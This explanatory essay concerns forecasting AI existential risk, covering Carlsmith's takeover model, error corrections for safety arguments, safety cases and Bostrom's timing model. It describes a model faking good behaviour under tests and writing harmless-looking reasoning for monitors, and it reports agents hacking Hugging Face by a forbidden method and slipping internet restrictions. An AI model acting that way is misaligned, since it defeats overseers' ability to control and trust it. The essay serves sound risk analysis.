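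*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites two estimates from 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, spoke of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 Amodei gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Neither he nor Bengio specified extinction or set a deadline.

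Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, later gave a higher estimate. On 23 October 2026 he told a conference in Delhi that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that he added, "It depends on what we do next", and that he was describing what would happen if companies kept creating AI as they do now. Other people's estimates may instead allow for new laws or better safety work, but few people say whether theirs do.

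These statements are useful evidence of what people close to the work believe. Hubinger and Coxon have seen systems that outsiders have not. But people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and colleagues influence one another. Commercial motives could also bias the statements in either direction, since a company may want its product to look harmless to regulators or powerful to investors. Coxon says the fear "is not a marketing stunt", but the philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people it might be, at least in part.

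### Multiplying the steps

Building a step-by-step model requires writing down how the catastrophe would happen. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks an AI takeover before 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
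| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause great harm | 65% |
| The problem grows until humans have permanently lost nearly all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

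The result is about 5%, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds such systems by 2070. If we assume that somebody does, the first two steps drop out and the remaining four multiply to about 10%, which is closer to the catastrophe probability as defined here. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His table lets critics show exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks engineers will catch nearly every dangerous system can change the fourth step from 65% to 10%, which brings the total below 1%. But the calculation looks more objective than it is, because all six inputs are opinions and small changes to them compound. Raising both 40% estimates to 60% and the fourth step from 65% to 80% increases the combined probability of the last four steps from 10% to 27%.

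Multiplication can give too low an answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying gives 1 in 16, or about 6%. But suppose she chose 50% because she doesn't know whether superintelligence is hard or easy to control, and thinks the two equally likely. If it's hard, each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and if it's easy, each fails 10% of the time. The real chance that all four fail is

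$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.33$$

which is five times as high. Her mistake was to keep using 50% after the first failure. That failure would be strong evidence that she lived in the hard world, and she should then put the second at 82%. Carlsmith's model asks for the right conditional probabilities, but it is difficult to supply them honestly for a world one has only imagined. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's does not include a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a virus.

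The same method can also give too high an estimate if the chain leaves out a point at which people could still intervene. Without the fifth step, Carlsmith's total would be 13%. Small overestimates also add up when there are many routes. If someone lists twenty separate ways for AI to end humanity, and gives each 1% because anything smaller feels dismissive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If a better estimate for each was 1 in 1,000, the total should have been 2%.

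For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find which events before a catastrophe would most change the interviewees' estimates of the risk. They turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. This method identifies what to watch for, though it doesn't immediately produce a better estimate. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI firms themselves calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence.

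### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates, because estimates of AI extinction lack what makes other forecasts believable. They first made the argument in 2024 and republished it in September 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

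An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable record. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't use any of these to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can sometimes manage without many past cases if they have a reliable theory. They can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts from observations and physics because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI, companies and governments will interact.

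That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the forecasters have any special knowledge. A good record on elections does not show skill at predicting an event unlike any before it. Scoring can't easily establish that skill for rare events either. A common method counts an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the gap between that number and the forecast. If the event doesn't occur, someone who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and someone who said 0.01% gets 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the first person thought the danger was a hundred times greater.

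They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that in a liberal democracy it should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials stop companies from releasing AI models openly, they deprive some people of real benefits, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate does not adequately explain the restriction to them.

Harford, whose worry is more practical, suspects that swapping estimates of doom may be a way of avoiding serious conversations about how to prevent it. He tells of a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. Even an accurate forecast would not have saved the company from planning for the wrong future.

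Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below that of an asteroid doing so. He argues that today's language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which humans got from evolution, and that engineers can build machines whose goals keep them subordinate. He expects AI to become safe as jet engines did, through repeated testing and improvement.

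### What the objections leave standing

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no validated method supports the 10% figure, and it is a mistake to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as a measurement. But their argument applies just as strongly to low figures, including the 1 in 1,000 in the running case. The developer can't use the objection to defend a launch, because it doesn't show that the probability is small.

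A government that does nothing is also acting on a controversial belief, namely that the danger is low enough to tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a better reason to interfere than to leave people alone. That rule is reasonable when people risk only themselves, but much weaker when a company's freedom to build includes the freedom to endanger everyone else.

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate. A commenter on Hanania's essay argued that a 2% or 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. Another pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be expecting governments to restrain AI. If so, their low estimates are not a reason to oppose restraint, just as a low forecast of fire deaths would not justify closing fire stations.

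Replies to scepticism about superintelligence itself depend on the pace of progress. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander answers the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate upwards. Alexander says he needs only to observe that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and to expect later models to keep improving until they surpass people. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is about to stop improving, but it doesn't establish that smarter systems will kill us.

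LeCun's point about the wish to dominate seems less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, while working on an assigned problem. They did damage by using a forbidden method to complete a task, which required no ambition. The hack was far less serious than extinction, and engineers can learn from it, as LeCun would expect. His comparison with jet engines holds as long as the failures are survivable, but people worried about superintelligence think one might not be.

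### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

The best-known comparison comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His highest estimate was 1 in 10, for AI that does not share human values. He explained in an interview that this combined an even chance that somebody would build AI more intelligent than humanity this century with about a 20% chance of disaster if they did.

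The 2022 tournament allows a second comparison. Its expert estimates for each danger come from different people, with AI specialists judging AI, nuclear specialists judging nuclear war, and so on.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
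| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Not asked separately | Not asked separately | Not asked separately |

AI is the top extinction risk in all three sets of figures. But in the last column, the superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. A nuclear war could plausibly kill a billion people, but killing the last survivors in remote places would be much harder, whereas a hostile superintelligence might search for them.

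The order of these risks is less certain than it looks in a table. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If his figure for engineered pandemics were three times too low and his figure for AI three times too high, pandemics would be at 10% and AI at about 3%, and the two would swap places. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new table. AI also makes the categories harder to separate. If someone uses an AI system to design a deadly virus, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics.

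The 2026 expert panel did not rank individual dangers, but it did estimate AI's share of the total risk. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills more than 10% of people by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI causes one. The median expert also attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, which would make it a greater danger than all other causes combined. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to roughly 30%, and nuclear war or a pandemic could be a larger risk.

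## Allowing for errors in the safety argument

The developer in the running case takes its figure of 1 in 1,000 from a safety argument, which may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out a way to allow for this. A risk calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming the calculation is right, but the people exposed to the risk need a probability that also allows for the chance that it is wrong.

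### The correction

There are two ways for a disaster to happen. Either the safety argument is sound and the small risk it allowed for comes true, or the argument is flawed and disaster follows. These cannot both be the case, so their probabilities add up. Let *r* be the risk the developer states, *f* the chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance of disaster if it does. Then

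$$\text{corrected risk} = r \times (1 - f) + d \times f$$

Suppose a scientific report puts the risk of some catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying those two chances gives 1 in a million, so the total risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

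Adding 1 in a million makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, but the correction matters more as the stated risk shrinks. Better measurements might lower the report's figure from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, but the chance of a mistake would still leave the total at about 1 in a million. Even a claim that disaster is impossible, like Bethe's about igniting the air, only sets *r* to zero, and the chance that the argument is mistaken remains.

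Allowing for an unknown error raises an estimate of 1 in a billion, even if the error is just as likely to mean that the true risk is lower. The true risk can be at most 1 in a billion below the estimate, but it can be far above it. For the same reason, the formula lowers an estimate that starts close to certainty.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody keeps reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at errors in other work. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. One team estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals fail to retract many flawed papers, so Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a minimum.

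People make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though a wrong dose can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

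An argument can also fail when its arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which also heats it. His theory was inadequate. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones. An argument is sound only if its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C) all hold up:

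$$1 - f = P(T) \times P(M \mid T) \times P(C)$$

Here P(M | T) is the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is.

Someone who is 99% sure of each should still see a 3% chance that at least one is wrong.

These error rates don't show how often a mistake overturns a conclusion, and most rounding errors don't overturn one. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to keep to one definition of a flaw. If every slip counts, flaws are common but *d* should be low, because few of them matter. If only mistakes that destroy the argument count, flaws are rarer and *d* should be higher. Multiplying the frequency of all slips by the danger from the fatal ones would exaggerate the risk.

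### The collider dispute

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it started up in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

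The physicist Wit Busza and three colleagues reviewed the danger and thought theory gave compelling reasons to rule it out. They also used evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have bombarded it for about 5 billion years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. Busza's group used its survival to calculate upper bounds on the chance that the collider would cause a disaster.

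Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000) showed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the bounds depended on which collisions count as similar to those in the machine. If iron striking iron is similar enough to gold striking gold, the Moon's survival limits the chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000. If only nuclei about as heavy as gold count, its survival gives no useful limit. Busza's group had noted this caveat in their analysis but left it out when they summarised their conclusions.

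Speed also matters. Any strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon flies onward and may break apart, whereas the collider's beams meet head-on, which can leave a strangelet moving slowly enough to survive. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space. Some strangelets made there would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. The three physicists called their limit "fool-proof", and Ord and colleagues give it as less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

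Kent found ways the argument could fail. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay during the long wait before a star formed. The stars would then look normal even if the collider were deadly. He also argued more generally, anticipating the correction formula, that to trust a bound of 1 in 100,000 we must be at least that sure of every assumption behind it.

Kent did not claim that the danger was large, and his objections did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. Busza's group had by then revised their report in response to earlier criticism. They now accepted that all the bounds from observation would fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties, and relied instead on the theoretical arguments, which they could not put a number on. They also said that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

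Small bounds can permit a lot of deaths. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Loosening it to 1 in 50,000 allows

$$6{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} = 120{,}000$$

and at 1 in 5,000 the figure is 1.2 million. By contrast, the limit from exploding stars allows about 120 over ten years of operation, but only if the argument for it is sound.

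That argument has around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to limit. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, which relied on survival as evidence of safety. As with the Trinity test, that evidence is weak. They repaired the argument and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed version.

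The safety case for the next machine, CERN's Large Hadron Collider, changed several times. Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, might do so under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which physicists had predicted but never observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation cast doubt on it.

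In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a longer argument that did not depend on evaporation. They still expected black holes to evaporate, but argued that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

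All five members of the safety group that relied on this paper were CERN physicists. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, said in 2010 that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument applied to every new worry. No court had examined the evidence either, because problems of jurisdiction had kept every lawsuit from reaching a ruling on the merits (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). CERN was right to replace weak arguments with better ones. But its verdict stayed the same each time the reason for it failed, so it cannot have depended much on any one of those reasons.

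### Replies to the correction

An upper bound on a risk is not an estimate of it. A risk of "less than 1 in 50,000" could be zero, though no amount of watching the Moon could prove that it is. It would therefore be wrong to say that the collider was expected to kill 120,000 people. But if a laboratory offers a bound as its reason for going ahead, the bound has to be low enough to justify the decision by itself. If the laboratory believes the true risk is far lower, it needs another argument to show this, and it must allow for errors in that argument too.

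Cosmic rays are a better answer. Collisions like these have already happened in nature in enormous numbers, many of them at higher energies than any machine can reach, and this evidence doesn't depend on any theory of strangelets being right. If the theory and the cosmic-ray argument both imply safety, the collisions can be dangerous only if both are flawed. The two aren't fully independent, because we still need theory to judge which natural collisions are similar enough. Even so, this evidence is much better than any we have for superintelligence, since we can't observe whether other planets have survived building one.

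Another reply is that an unknown flaw could also make inaction dangerous. Taken to an extreme, the correction would seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel for colliders, because people had described how running a collider could cause a disaster but not how going without one could. With superintelligence, people have described dangers on both sides. Going without it could leave us exposed to engineered diseases, for example, which a friendly system might prevent. The correction should therefore also apply to estimates of the baseline risk.

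Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is and that the report's estimate of 1 in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the risk is really 1 in a million. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### The corrected risk in the running case

The developer says 0.1%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 10% chance that the launch kills everyone if so. Then

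$$0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109$$

or about 1.1%. Imagine 10,000 planets, each launching a superintelligence on the basis of an equally good argument. On 9,000 of them the argument is sound, and 9 of those are destroyed. On the other 1,000 it is flawed, and 100 of those are destroyed. More than nine-tenths of the destruction comes from flawed arguments.

The two 10% figures are assumptions. A 10% chance of a flaw is well above the estimated retraction rates, but those rates are only a minimum for how often papers are flawed. They also come from established sciences, while nobody has tested a safety argument on a superintelligence. The chance of disaster given a flaw should be what we would estimate if the developer had offered no argument. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% is a reasonable starting point, although it also covers permanent disempowerment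 and is not about a single launch.

Expected deaths rise from 8 million to about 87 million. A launch that removed a 0.3% danger of extinction from war and disease would make humanity safer if its own risk were 0.1%. At 1.1%, it would more than triple the danger, unless the 0.3% figure is much too low.

| Stated risk | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of disaster given a flaw | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
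| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.09% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 9.07% |

Cutting the stated risk a thousandfold barely changes the total risk, but making a flaw ten times less likely cuts the total by more than four-fifths. So the developer would do more good by paying people to find mistakes in its argument than by refining the 0.1%. The table also shows that if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both 1%, the developer's figure is nearly right and the correction can be ignored.

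### What would count as independent evidence about AI

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers present a written safety argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes something similar for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

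The guidelines combine three protections. Alignment training is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, containment keeps it inside a sealed computing environment, and monitoring tracks its actions and can pause it. The guidelines do not cover the release of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, so they would not determine whether to launch the system in the running case. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether they would be enough but thinks fully adopting them would be a great improvement.

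Several protections help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the developer in the running case adds another argument for safety, which also has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that either argument is enough if sound. If their flaws are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time and the corrected risk falls from 1.09% to 0.2%. But if a flaw in one means a 50% chance of a flaw in the other, both fail 5% of the time and the risk falls only to about 0.6%.

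OpenAI's three protections could share a flaw. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well during alignment checks, make no attempt to escape while engineers probed its containment, and write harmless-looking reasoning for the monitors. The evidence for all three protections would then be misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its thoughts. Evidence from inside the model's network would be more independent than another test of its behaviour, provided researchers could show they were reading the network correctly.

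Passing many tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *should the ai safety community prioritize safety cases*, warns of failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If a model fails 3 times in every 1,000 attempts, it still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. Over a million uses, it would fail about 3,000 times, and even one failure by a superintelligence might be catastrophic.

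Repeated reviews of a safety argument may add little if the reviewers share the same training and hopes. In 2007, a Large Hadron Collider magnet broke apart during a test after four engineering reviews had missed what the head of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces". Kent recommends appointing a separate team to argue that the project is dangerous, as do Ord and colleagues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using teams of its strongest models to attack the company's containment, and a review process that runs through an internal advisory group and a board committee. These checks are useful, but outsiders with full access, their own tests and nothing to gain from a launch would provide more independent evidence.

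Smaller failures can test a safety argument before a fatal one does. If the argument implies that escapes from containment should be extremely rare and one happens within weeks, the argument is probably wrong. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face hack showed why it should not rely on containment alone. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. These incidents make it hard to defend a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument of this kind is flawed, though two are too few to estimate a failure rate.

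Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that commercial pressure will push auditors to accept weak cases. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, gives a reason to take this seriously. Engineers normally argue that a system is safe under the particular conditions they designed it for, and he doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply their methods to highly capable AI. A superintelligence that acts throughout the world and changes it would not stay within such conditions for long. If Westover is right, 10% is too low an estimate of the chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw. At 50%, with the other numbers unchanged, the corrected risk is about 5%.

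## Comparing the risk with the deaths that delay would allow

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could save them all, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. A developer who waits to make a system safer has to weigh those deaths against the lives the extra safety would save.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when delaying superintelligence is worthwhile. He finds that, under many assumptions, people alive today would live longer on average if somebody launched it soon, even at a high risk of killing everyone. This shocked some readers because he is known for warning about extinction from AI.

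He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He counts how many years they live and how good those years are, but not income, which Charles Jones's economic models include. He models risk as the chance of human extinction, so he leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills nobody.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes rejuvenation treatments would keep everyone's annual chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

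If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average remaining life when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have.

The general condition uses four quantities. The annual death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. At a constant death rate *m*, average remaining life is 1/*m*, so launching wins if

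$$(1-x)\,\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence cures some diseases but can't stop ageing, and people gain only 20 years. Then *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/60, and if life is no better than before, the threshold is

$$x < 1 - \frac{40}{60} \approx 33\%$$

If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

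Bostrom calls the estimate of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill young people. But nobody has yet stopped human ageing, and a safe system could still fail to do so. He also assumes that everyone would get the treatment, although many people today die of diseases that doctors know how to cure.

Because of this arithmetic, Bostrom compares the launch to surgery rather than Russian roulette. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. That is true of each person now alive, but humanity as a whole has no known fatal illness. The launch would also be an operation on eight billion people at once, most of whom are in no immediate danger.

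### How long to wait

A developer can usually do something between launching today and never launching. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed share *g* of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. If the risk today is *p*₀, then the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−rt), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Average remaining life for someone alive today is

$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

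The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the years of life that follow.

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer for those who live to see it, but some people die first and lose their chance at 1,400 years. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

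$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

so a developer whose risk is above *p*\* should wait, for

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0}{p^*}\right)$$

years. If the risk is already below *p*\*, launching immediately gives the longest average life. When safety work halves the risk every year, *r* is 0.693 and *p*\* is 3.4%.

The table shows some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

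| Share of risk removed each year | Risk today: 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

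In the model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow, because very fast work soon makes the risk small and very slow work barely reduces it. For example, if a 50% risk falls by a hundredth of its value each year, waiting a year cuts the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die. Under the model, it is therefore better to build superintelligence at once despite the 50% risk. That result is a good reason to look closely at what the model leaves out.

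### The running case

Allowing for errors in the developer's safety argument raised the risk in the running case from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Suppose that another year's work would halve it to 0.55%, and that 2.5% of people die each year, as Bostrom assumes. Average remaining life is then

$$\text{launch now: } 0.989 \times 1400 \approx 1385 \text{ years}$$

$$\text{wait a year: } 0.975 \times 0.9945 \times 1400 + 1 \approx 1358 \text{ years}$$

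Launching now adds more than 25 years of life per person compared with waiting a year. No amount of safety work could change this result, because even removing the entire 1.1% risk would not make up for the 2.5% of people who would die during that year.

If the risk starts at 20% and a year's work halves it to 10%, the result reverses:

$$\text{launch now: } 0.80 \times 1400 = 1120 \text{ years}$$

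$$\text{wait a year: } 0.975 \times 0.90 \times 1400 + 1 \approx 1230 \text{ years}$$

A second year of work is worth it too, and the best wait is the 2.6 years in the table.

But an annual death rate of 2.5% overstates the deaths that a short wait would allow. Bostrom uses it because a constant 2.5% gives an average of 40 remaining years. Actual death rates start low and climb with age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity each year. At that rate, if the risk halves yearly, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 1.0% rather than 3.4%. The developer in the running case should then wait about six weeks, and a developer starting from a 20% risk should wait 4.3 years.

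A plain count of deaths gives a similarly close result. Launching at a 1.1% risk would cause 87 million expected deaths, so waiting a year to halve the risk would save about 44 million expected lives, but 62 million people would die during that year. Launching now therefore saves more lives only if the system would have prevented more than about 70% of those 62 million deaths.

That is a lot to expect in the first year. Bostrom himself notes that new medicines need clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. He is writing about AI that falls just short of AGI, but people would also have to test and distribute a superintelligence's cures, unless it found a way to avoid these steps. Launching a year later would still delay the cures by a year, but because of this lag, even an immediate launch would come too late for many of the people who are dying now.

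### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Many people care more about the next few years than about the distant future. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year count for about 3% less than the one before. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 of today's years, and the 40 are worth about 18, which lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a hundredth each year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

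A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise again to 72%. With a 20% risk that halves every year, the best wait would be 1.9 years instead of 2.6. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, it would be worth waiting whenever the risk was above about 7% and halving yearly, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that life.

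Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it leaves their average lifespan unchanged. He represents this by raising the total value of a life to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics, so that doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. This lengthens the 1.9-year wait to 2.3 years. In the now-or-never choice without discounting, it would lower the threshold only from 97% to 93%. That small change may reflect the formula more than people's actual aversion to risk, since the formula comes from research on ordinary lifespans and health, far from a gamble over 1,400 years.

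He then lets developers learn about the risk through tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four times out of five. Under the best plan, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of launching on a fixed date.

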